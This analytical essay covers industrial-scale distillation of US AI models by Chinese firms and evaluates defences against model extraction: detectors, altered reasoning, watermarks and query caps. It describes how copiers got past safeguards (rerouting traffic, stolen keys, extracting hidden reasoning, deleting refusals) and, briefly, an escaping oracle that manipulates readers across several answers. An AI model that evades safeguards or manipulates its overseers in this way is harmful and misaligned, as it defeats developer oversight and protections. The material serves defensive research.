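On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

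According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers, and aggregators that automatically obscure who sent a request. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another.

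The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company with a strong research programme of its own might collect just as much data, and billions of tokens is a modest amount for training a language model.

The advisory is also careless in places. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. DeepSeek continued to update V3 after that, so the agencies may have only the dates wrong.

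### How much the copied answers helped

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

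The description is accurate, since Anthropic and Google both call distillation a legitimate method, and large developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The two companies object to distillation done covertly and without permission. Prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, though the developers of open models publish them for others to use.

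Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appealed to teams short of computing power because they could use one expensive query repeatedly.

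Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security concluded that engineering alone did not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency, a finding compatible with either view.

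Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made a more detailed sceptical case after Anthropic's February announcement. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion and could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Olmo 3 had used 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable.

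Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. Adding a teacher's answers to a training programme is difficult, and sometimes makes the imitator unexpectedly worse. His main argument was that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and another model's answers cannot replace them.

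The September figures weaken the first part of Lambert's argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times its February total. At his rate of tokens per exchange, all 190 million exchanges would come to between 2 and 5 trillion tokens, though that rate may not apply to requests that only graded or cleaned text. His argument about reinforcement learning is stronger, but the companies also used Claude to grade answers and write practice tasks, and reinforcement learning needs both. A few billion tokens from a good teacher model could also make a company's own later training more productive, as distillation did in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

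### Whether the copying is unlawful

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the law on taking a competitor's answers without permission is unsettled. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported that in June 2026 they did not cover unauthorised distillation, even on a large scale.

The developers therefore rely mainly on their terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to develop competing models, and Google forbids distilling Gemini without permission and warns that violators may face legal action. Enforcing such terms against anonymous accounts run from another country would be hard. Lambert points out that the terms had existed for years and that nobody had acted against the smaller developers who broke them.

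The methods of access raise separate legal questions. Anthropic says that the resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and sometimes used stolen access keys. Paying with a stolen card is a crime almost everywhere, regardless of how the answers are used. US officials warned in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. That was a diplomatic position, and the House committee's reference to "unlawful" distillation was a political one, so a court might disagree with either.

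The American developers' own conduct complicates their complaint. In September 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Fortune (2026) mentioned the settlement in its report on the February accusations. The settlement does not directly affect whether a competitor may train on Claude's answers, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to present the dispute as simple theft.

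### Safeguards in the copies

Anthropic argues that unauthorised distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because the copies lack the original's safeguards. In February it said the safeguards were unlikely to survive copying, and in September it said they do not transfer. This is plausible, because some of Claude's safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, and an imitator trained on Claude's answers does not acquire them. Refusals among the logged answers could teach an imitator to refuse, but a trainer who wanted only the abilities could delete those refusals.

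Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. This agrees with the earlier experiment that used harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model.

A company that copies a model can add its own safeguards. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) and reduced that ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a model launch. The reduction may not last once anyone can download and retrain the model, since suppressed abilities came back quickly in the unlearning experiments.

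A model's safeguards can affect whether a company copies it. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model. It gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way, and turned to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. One developer's precautions may therefore do little if a rival offers similar abilities with fewer restrictions. This problem would not arise with an oracle far ahead of every other system.

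### Three months behind

If copying works well, the copiers' models should stay close to the originals. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index made for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

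Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Copying might produce this difference between public and private tests if trainers mostly asked teachers questions like those in public tests. Lambert's simpler explanation for part of it is that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

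A gap of three months does not show how much copying contributed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, and Meta is not among the accused companies. An open-weight model could evidently get that close without a covert campaign. Comparing Kimi with Ergo does not help much, because Moonshot and Amazon differ in their designs, data and staff as well as in any use of Claude. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

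The nearest thing to a natural experiment came in the autumn of 2026. American developers had strengthened their defences against copying, and for about two months Chinese companies released no flagship model that drew much attention. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明) describes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) how easily people took the lull as proof that Chinese models had depended on copying. Moonshot then announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, with the defences still in place. She Zongming considers this a clear counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that its previous model, K3, had improved mainly through original changes to its architecture.

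K3.1 Pro does count against the most extreme version of that idea. But Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the defences improved or through undetected accounts. Maier reports that the new model differs from K3 mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. This fits Lambert's argument. The lull could also have had ordinary causes, such as the time needed to prepare a flagship model.

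To directly measure the effect of copying, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. Anthropic says its own distillation research found significant gains in the abilities the campaigns targeted, using fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gives no figures. Even a precise figure would not show how Moonshot or Alibaba would have done without access to American models. They would have spent the money and staff time on something else, such as more reinforcement learning or answers from weaker open models, and might have been delayed by a few weeks or by most of a year.

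## Tests of detection, hidden reasoning and altered answers

An oracle's owner can check customers' questions for signs of copying, or change the oracle's output to make it less useful as training data. Researchers have tested many defences of both kinds, mostly with small language models, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported how its own measures had performed against real copying campaigns.

### Detecting a copier from the traffic

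A single question rarely identifies a copier, because most extraction methods use questions an honest customer might also ask, such as ones about medical facts. The overall mix of questions is more revealing, since a drug company would keep asking about the few proteins it works on, while someone copying an oracle's knowledge of chemistry would want to cover every protein.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector that looks only at the mix. A sentence encoder turns each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector takes a window of 1,500 questions and compares it with equally large samples of past honest traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

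MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are questions from the new window, y and y′ are honest questions, and k measures the similarity of two vectors. Suppose honest questions have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another. If the new window is also honest, its questions should have the same average similarity to one another and to the earlier honest questions, so its score is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If the new questions have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another but still 0.40 to the honest ones, the score is 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0.10.

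The detector sets its alarm level by comparing honest samples with each other and finding the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed. It needs no examples of attacks. A new window's score is averaged over 20 honest samples, which smooths out random variation and probably explains why false alarms were much rarer than 5%.

In tests on 14 pairings of attack questions with honest traffic, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows. It flagged every window in which at least 25% of the questions came from an attacker, 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. Detection gets harder quickly as the attacker's share falls because the score depends on the square of that share. At 5%, the score is about 1/400 of the score for a window full of attack questions.

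If an oracle took a million questions a day, an attacker who sent 5% of them would get 50,000 answers a day. The detector would check about 670 windows a day and flag more than half of them, so the owner would soon know that something was wrong, but not which accounts were responsible. At 1%, which the tests did not include, the score would be 25 times smaller than at 5%, and the attacker could still collect 3.6 million answers a year.

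About two windows a day would trigger false alarms, few enough for staff to investigate. But in most of the tests the honest traffic came from one narrow task, such as rating film reviews, so other questions stood out. An oracle's customers would ask about many subjects, and their interests would change from week to week.

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, cited earlier on query budgets, gave less favourable results. They ran six extraction attacks and tested each of ten defences against some of them. Three of the defences were traffic detectors. One of these, the MMD detector, flagged all 20 batches from an attack that uses templates and follow-ups to generate its questions from three starting questions. It missed all 20 batches from the simplest attack, which takes questions from a fixed pool made up mostly of real users' requests to chatbots.

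These batches held only 50 questions each, so the detector had much less data than in June. But larger batches can help only if the attacker's questions differ from honest ones. When Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, the questions came from ordinary users, so analyzing their subject matter could not have shown what Moonshot meant to do with the answers.

### Altering the reasoning

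An owner who cannot identify the copiers can make the output worse training data for everyone. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, introduced by Savani and colleagues in 2025, changes how the teacher chooses each token of its reasoning.

1. The owner picks a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown imitator, and some test problems that represent the ability to be protected. Calculus gives g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ would most increase its loss on those problems.
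2. The owner makes a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a small number. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Before the teacher writes a token, both proxies give a probability to every candidate token v. The harm score is d(v) = [log r′(v) − log r(v)]/ε, where r′ is the worse proxy's probability and r the original's. If the score is positive, training an imitator to write v should push its weights in roughly the harmful direction.
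4. The teacher then chooses v with probability proportional to p(v) × e^(λd(v)), where p(v) is its usual probability and λ sets the strength of the defence.

For example, suppose the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their harm scores are −2 and 3. With λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.6 × e^(−0.2) = 0.49 and 0.4 × e^(0.3) = 0.54. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52, so the more harmful token is now slightly more likely. The teacher could plausibly have written either token, and the method relies on many such small substitutions adding up.

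The method also makes the teacher worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that an imitator's accuracy on school-level word problems fell by about 40% at a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20%. Few paying customers would accept a teacher that much less accurate. Accuracy scores also miss some of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which the final answer was correct but the reasoning had switched languages or broken into meaningless fragments.

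The protection is weaker against an attacker who cleans the data. Libon and colleagues noticed that the altered reasoning often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these before training raised the imitator's accuracy significantly, without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. In earlier tests, the attacker was assumed to ask each question once and train on whatever came back. A real attacker could ask the same question several times and keep the best reply. Libon and colleagues therefore want researchers who test a defence to report how many queries the attacker can make, how many different questions they have, and what the interface allows.

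Some alterations are harder to remove. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning. Imitators trained on this reasoning did badly even when DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, had first reworded it and reordered its sentences. DIPPER is an old tool, though, and a current language model could rewrite the reasoning much more thoroughly.

The October benchmark tested three methods of altering answers against three of its attacks. DOGe retrains the teacher so that imitators learn less from its output, and trace rewriting uses a model to revise each reply before release. The table shows the imitator's average accuracy on six tests, in per cent, after 1,000 queries.

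| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains directly on the replies | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Grows its own questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Also learns to prefer the teacher's replies to its own | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, and no other was more than about one point. In two combinations, the imitator did slightly better with the defence. Trace rewriting was the most consistent, but its largest effect was 0.8 points. These results may understate how well the defences work, because a defence can only take away what the teacher's replies added, and the benchmark's general questions seem to have added little. Antidistillation sampling was also designed for long reasoning about a particular kind of problem.

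### The difficulty with deliverables

The owner can alter the oracle's reasoning because a customer can still use a correct answer when the text before it is a little strange. Altering the answer itself is harder to do without making it worse. If one of ten candidate molecules binds best, the owner can only alter the answer by naming a worse molecule. Changing a step in a proof usually breaks it. The owner could choose between two equally good molecules, or two valid proofs, and release the one that would teach an imitator less, but the imitator would still get a correct example.

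Some defences therefore give bad answers only to suspected copiers. Diao and colleagues mention a 2020 method that returns wrong labels for unfamiliar kinds of input and correct labels for the rest. They also describe QUEEN, a 2025 system that tracks how sensitive a user's questions are and alters the model's scores once that sensitivity passes a threshold. Caliber, from August 2026, gradually degrades the output for flagged accounts. For deliverables, this might mean naming the second-best molecule. A customer flagged by mistake would still get something useful, but a copier would also learn a good deal of chemistry from such answers.

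The main objection to giving bad answers is that some honest customers would receive them because of mistaken flags. With a million questions a day and the false-alarm rate from the June tests, about 3,000 honest questions a day would get worse answers. Unlike a customer whose account is blocked, who can complain, one who receives a subtly inferior molecule might spend months developing it. A copier with a laboratory assay or a proof checker can discard the bad answers before training. Degraded answers would therefore do copiers the most harm in fields where results are hard to check, which is also where honest customers would be least likely to notice them.

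### Giving different accounts the same answer

Diao and colleagues' defence leaves the quality of every answer unchanged and makes extra accounts less useful to a copier. The provider sorts questions into buckets by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each bucket. A secret function turns the bucket and the count into the random seed for the model's answer. A customer with one account gets a new seed each time, so the answers vary as much as they would without the defence. A copier who asks a similar question from 50 new accounts gets the same seed 50 times, so the answers are much the same.

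The teacher in these experiments was a large Qwen model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43.6% of the school-level word problems before training, 73.4% after training on ordinary answers and 62.7% after training on answers with shared seeds. Across five pairings of an imitator with a test, the defence removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement that ordinary answers produced.

The copier in this experiment asked each question in ten different wordings, which suits the defence. One who asked ten different questions instead would probably lose less. A copier who worked out the buckets could also send similar questions through a single account, so that each got a fresh seed. The defence may also need nearly complete sharing to have much effect. In a test with image generators, the distance between the imitator's images and real ones (lower is better) rose only from 8.5 to 9.2 when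 the strength of the sharing and the accuracy of the buckets were both set to 0.7. With both at 0.9, it rose to 21.1.

Shared seeds have no effect on questions with one correct answer, because an accurate oracle gives that answer whatever the seed. They would have more effect when the oracle designs a molecule and has many good ones to choose from. But two rival drug companies with the same target could then receive the same molecule, and only one could patent it. Diao and colleagues mention a similar side effect for researchers who legitimately test a model from many accounts, and suggest giving them separate access.

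### Marks that survive training

Watermarks help an owner recognise a copy. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as marked at each step. The model slightly favours marked tokens, which a reader without the key would not notice. If a quarter of the vocabulary is marked, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 250 marked ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 300 is more than three and a half standard deviations higher and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 texts.

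In 2024 Sander and colleagues found that an imitator trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for marked tokens. They called such text "radioactive", and could detect the effect even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked. Detection could give an owner evidence for a lawsuit or a reason to close an account, but it cannot prevent copying.

The October benchmark tested three schemes of this kind and found no mark that reliably passed to imitators trained on 1,000 replies. One scheme often gave no signal. The most worrying result came from the detector for radioactive text. For the attack that grows its own questions, it put the odds that the imitator's preference for marked tokens was due to chance at about one in 40 million, but it gave almost exactly the same odds for an imitator trained on unmarked replies. An owner who relied on this detector would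 have falsely accused the second imitator's maker.

Liu and colleagues also tested a method that needs no mark. They gave the suspect model and the teacher the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measured how often their answers matched. Three real imitators agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Four models that had not been trained on the teacher's replies agreed on 28% to 71%. The 71% came from a model by the teacher's own developer, which explains some of the agreement, but the method still ranked real imitators below the other models more often than above them.

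A copier can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the replies before training. Liu and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the replies with DIPPER and by translating them into French and back. Paraphrasing lowered the imitator's average accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the watermark, and translation lowered it by 5.2 to 11.4 points. Both also made the imitator's replies much less similar to the teacher's, which matters little to a copier who only wants the teacher's abilities. Rewriting weakened the radioactive signal, but that signal was already too faint to count as evidence, so the experiment is better evidence of how much rewriting harms the imitator than of whether it removes a watermark. The experiment also didn't include methods that alter reasoning, so it doesn't show how well those survive paraphrasing.

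All three watermarks depend on word choice, and a deliverable supplied without explanation may contain no words. An owner could instead hide a mark by using the key to choose between molecules that are about equally good. Honest customers would lose almost nothing, and paraphrasing could not remove the mark, because changing the molecule would change the answer. However, each molecule would carry very little of the signal, so detection would probably require many molecules.

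### Withholding the reasoning, and Anthropic's results

Withholding the reasoning is simpler than altering it. OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries instead, which also disadvantages honest users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that a summary can introduce false statements or leave out an important step, and that this erodes trust. A deliverables-only oracle would release no account of its reasoning, so its customers would have to rely entirely on testing the result.

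Hiding the reasoning only helps if customers cannot get the model to reveal it, as the campaigns against Claude showed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. Xu Chao (许超) describes the measures behind this figure in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

Some of the measures restrict access to stored reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered by reopening it in new sessions. On several recent models, accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot change the conversation around stored reasoning, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. According to an Anthropic help page, the restriction on changing conversations applies to all API accounts on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

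Classifiers also detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. This figure is not directly comparable with the June detector's 0.3%, because a classifier can recognise a request for hidden reasoning from its content, whereas the June detector had to pick up a slight shift in the mix of innocent questions. An oracle's owner could use such a classifier against customers who try to extract the oracle's method, but not against those who only collect its answers.

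Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began.

Some honest developers have had to update their software because they had legitimate reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation. A few will have harmless requests blocked and still pay for them. Anthropic says it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic came to trillions of tokens. It acknowledges that doing nothing would have been easier, and warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did.

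The 90 to 99% figure refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It doesn't measure how good the resulting copies are, and it presumably leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. A distiller who loses access to the full reasoning can still train on summaries and answers, or reconstruct the missing reasoning from them. In Anthropic's test on real programming tasks, an imitator trained on full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

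Even a 99% reduction could leave enough data to train on. The campaigns Anthropic had counted by September totalled about 190 million exchanges with Claude. One per cent of that is 1.9 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's imitators, although many of the exchanges with Claude contained no reasoning.

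## Query budgets and access limits for an oracle

Even when detection and altered answers work, most customers keep the answers they have received. An oracle's owner can also limit how many questions the oracle answers, for whom and in what form, so that nobody collects enough answers to train an imitator. These limits hinder honest customers too, so the owner needs limits that hinder someone training an imitator much more than they hinder a drug company trying to treat one disease.

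### An oracle with a short list of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only pick from a list of permitted answers. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the oracle's owners would estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter answers.

Limiting an oracle to short answers is meant to prevent manipulation. An oracle that wanted to escape might talk its readers into releasing it, which is hard to do in one word. But it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that look harmless. Suppose the owners trust any message of up to 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each is not safe, because the halves might combine into something harmful. The owners would have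 to check the first half before asking for the second.

Limiting the length of each answer does not by itself prevent copying, since a thousand short answers can still make a training set. Checking each answer before asking for the next does not help either, because someone copying the oracle wants correct answers.

The paper's other design, a "counterfactual" oracle, earns its reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system checks it, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke place no limit on how much it can write, so its owner could be safe from manipulation and still hand out an excellent training set for imitators.

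A short list of allowed answers also makes an oracle less useful. It can choose the best of ten molecules that chemists have already thought of, but it cannot propose a new one. Nobody seems to have measured how much help is lost as messages get shorter. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) suggested an experiment that could measure this, in which a strong chess program would advise a weaker player with messages ranging from one suggested move to several moves with reasons. The experiment was meant to show when the player should trust an adviser that might be trying to make it lose. Researchers could also train an imitator on the advice at each message length, and compare how much the player and the imitator each gain from longer messages.

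### Counting the bits in a log

If an oracle answers each question by choosing one of 16 options, each answer reveals at most 4 bits, so a thousand answers reveal at most 4,000 bits. Even if each question depends on the earlier answers, the oracle can give at most 2^4000 different sequences of answers. A trainer with a fixed base model, a fixed training method and no other source of information can therefore produce at most 2^4000 different imitators. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe the change that would make the base model a good copy of the oracle, these answers cannot single out that change.

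One long design reveals much more than the thousand choices together. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows the language. A design of 5,000 words has about 30,000 characters, so it holds roughly 30,000 bits, more than seven times as many as the choices. A document full of unfamiliar measurements would hold more.

The 4,000 bits are an upper limit. If the base model already gives the oracle's choice a probability of one half, learning that choice adds only 1 bit. A capable base model therefore learns less from each answer, but it also has less left to learn.

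### How little a capable base model may need

The number of bits in the oracle's answers limits how much information they add, but it doesn't limit what the imitator can do after training on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on single problems in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Training on one problem raised the model's score on MATH500, the set of competition problems used earlier, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on all 1,209 problems in the collection gave the same score. Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, raised the score by about 30 points or more.

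The answer key for the wind problem listed 12.8, which the untrained model had given in 6.3% of its attempts, so the key supplied about 4 bits, as much as one choice among 16 options. Those 4 bits cannot have contained the mathematics. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the right form. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no answer key, raised the score by 27.4 points. The method helped much less with two problems on which the model rarely earned a reward, and an oracle's most valuable answers would be to questions like those.

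*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how small a useful change to a model can be. Reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers, or 208 bits in total, in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. Accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. In another set of tests, the model scored 88.2% on the same benchmark before this training, so part of that gain probably depends on how the test was run. On MATH500, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% when training could change every parameter.

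Fifty-two choices among 16 options also hold 208 bits, but finding the right change still took thousands of problems, so 52 answers might not have been enough. Training the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions also worked less well than training them with a reward, reaching only 83% on the word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because an imitator has to treat every word of a solution as equally important, whereas a reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeded. They think the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style. Their results cover only mathematics, and Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems.

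A yes/no oracle could supply such a reward. A customer could submit an imitator's attempts and ask whether each is correct, much as DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. The word-problem training made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so it would need about 90,000 verdicts. Capping the number of questions could prevent this, but restricting the oracle to a short list of permitted answers could not, since each verdict is only a yes or no.

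### Ten years of deliverables

Suppose an oracle gives 200 answers a year, each 5,000 words long. After ten years it has released 2,000 answers totaling ten million words, or about 13 million tokens. By Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English, that text contains 60 million bits of information.

The table compares this log with volumes from earlier sections and from one new experiment. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models on the scores a larger one gave to the answer options in 12,042 multiple-choice exam questions.

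| Log | Answers | Content of each answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example oracle, ten years | 2,000 | 5,000-word deliverable | Unknown |
| *s1* | 1,000 | Reasoning and answer | From 8 to 15 of 30 competition problems |
| Zhang and colleagues, R1's answers only | 10,000 | Answer, often with some working | MATH500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0% |
| *Caliber*, no defence | 12,042 | Scores for the options | Gains of 3 to 7 points |
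| DeepSeek's imitators of R1 | 800,000 | Mostly reasoning and answer | 72.6% on AIME 2024 for the 32-billion-parameter imitator |
| Alibaba's campaign against Claude | 151 million | One exchange | Unknown |
| Mészáros and colleagues, chess | 525 million | Best move | Average amateur |
| Ruoss and colleagues, chess | 15.3 billion | Chance of winning after a move | Rated 2895 against people |

Zhang and colleagues' log is the fairest comparison for this kind of material, because their imitator started from a capable base model and was trained without reasoning traces. But the imitator's teacher was not superhuman, and the imitator may have scored lower more because it stopped working through problems than because the log lacked useful content.

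*s1* is closest in the number of answers. The comparison is unfair for an oracle that only names a molecule, because *s1* supplied reasoning along with the answers. It is fairer for an oracle that writes proofs or programs, since these include much of the reasoning behind them.

The chess moves are the best comparison for a new and superhuman skill. The chess log has about 260,000 times as many moves as the example has deliverables, but this exaggerates the difference because a move carries much less information than a deliverable. A choice among 30 legal moves carries at most 4.9 bits, so the chess log holds at most 2.6 billion bits, about 43 times as many as the oracle's log. However, the chess network was trained from scratch, unlike an imitator built on a capable base model.

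Alibaba's figure, which comes from Anthropic, shows how much an outsider managed to collect. It is not evidence of how much an imitator needs.

The volumes in the table are measured or counted, except for the example oracle's, but none is a threshold at which copying begins to work. The closest thing to a measured threshold comes from chess, where the larger networks stopped memorising the log somewhere between 17 million and 168 million scored labels. Any threshold for an oracle is an inference. Two thousand varied deliverables are probably too few to teach a whole new field of chemistry, but they could be more than enough to bring out a skill the base model nearly has.

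Theory does not provide a safe number of queries either. The *Caliber* paper notes that finding a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction is still an open problem. Counting bits gives a minimum number only if someone knows how much the base model needs to change.

Protection against extraction is easier to measure for memorised text than for a skill. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines a protection level b, at which anyone would need at least 2^b queries on average to make the model reproduce a protected passage. At b = 32, that is more than four billion queries. A tester can estimate b because the passage is a fixed string of words, but a skill has no fixed string to test for.

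### A total cap and a cap for each subject

A cap on the total number of answers limits what copiers can collect, even if all the customers work together. It also leaves most of the oracle's capacity unused. If the oracle could answer a million questions a day but its owner allowed only 200 answers a year, the owner would have to save them for problems like developing a new antibiotic and leave the rest to weaker systems.

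The cap has to limit how much each answer contains as well as the number of answers. A customer allowed one 5,000-word answer could ask for a table of 2,500 molecules, with a binding strength for each. Two hundred such tables a year would give someone training an imitator 500,000 labelled examples. The owner could count each result against the cap, or refuse requests for long lists of predictions.

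A cap for each subject stops a copier from using the whole query budget on one skill. If the oracle's 2,000 answers are spread evenly over 40 unrelated subjects, each subject gets 50, which guarantees little. With an allowed error of 5%, a candidate rule that is wrong just over 5% of the time still has nearly an 8% chance of matching all 50 answers. If all 2,000 answers concern one subject, the sample bound from learning theory guarantees that a copier can learn any rule that takes up to 137 bits to describe, with a 1% risk of an unrepresentative log. A million answers are enough for a rule of about 72,000 bits.

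This is why a few hundred diverse answers differ so much from a million answers on one task. The calculation treats each answer as only right or wrong, but an answer containing a long design gives the imitator more information than that, so the figures are not safe limits for an oracle.

The subjects also have to share little that an imitator could learn. If the same chemistry governs how molecules bind to 40 proteins, an imitator can learn it from the combined answers, even if a drug company counts the proteins as 40 subjects. General habits may carry over between less closely related subjects too. In the single-problem experiments, training on one geometry problem often improved a model's algebra.

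The cap is hardest on customers who work on a single topic. For example, a company developing a drug needs to ask again about the same protein when its first molecule turns out to be toxic.

### Repeated and varied questions

An owner could also refuse to answer the same question twice. This helps if the owner adds random noise to the answers, because a copier who repeats a question can average the noise away. In one *Caliber* experiment with an image classifier, an imitator trained on one noisy answer per image reached 50.0% accuracy. Averaging 16 answers per image raised this to 60.4%, almost the same as with no noise. When the noise was fixed for each image, so that repeated queries returned the same scores, 16 queries per image gave only 50.3%.

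A copier can get around a limit on repeated questions by rewording or slightly changing the question, which produces fresh noise. If the oracle's answers contain no noise, the copier has nothing to average away. The limit would also stop honest customers from asking for a second design.

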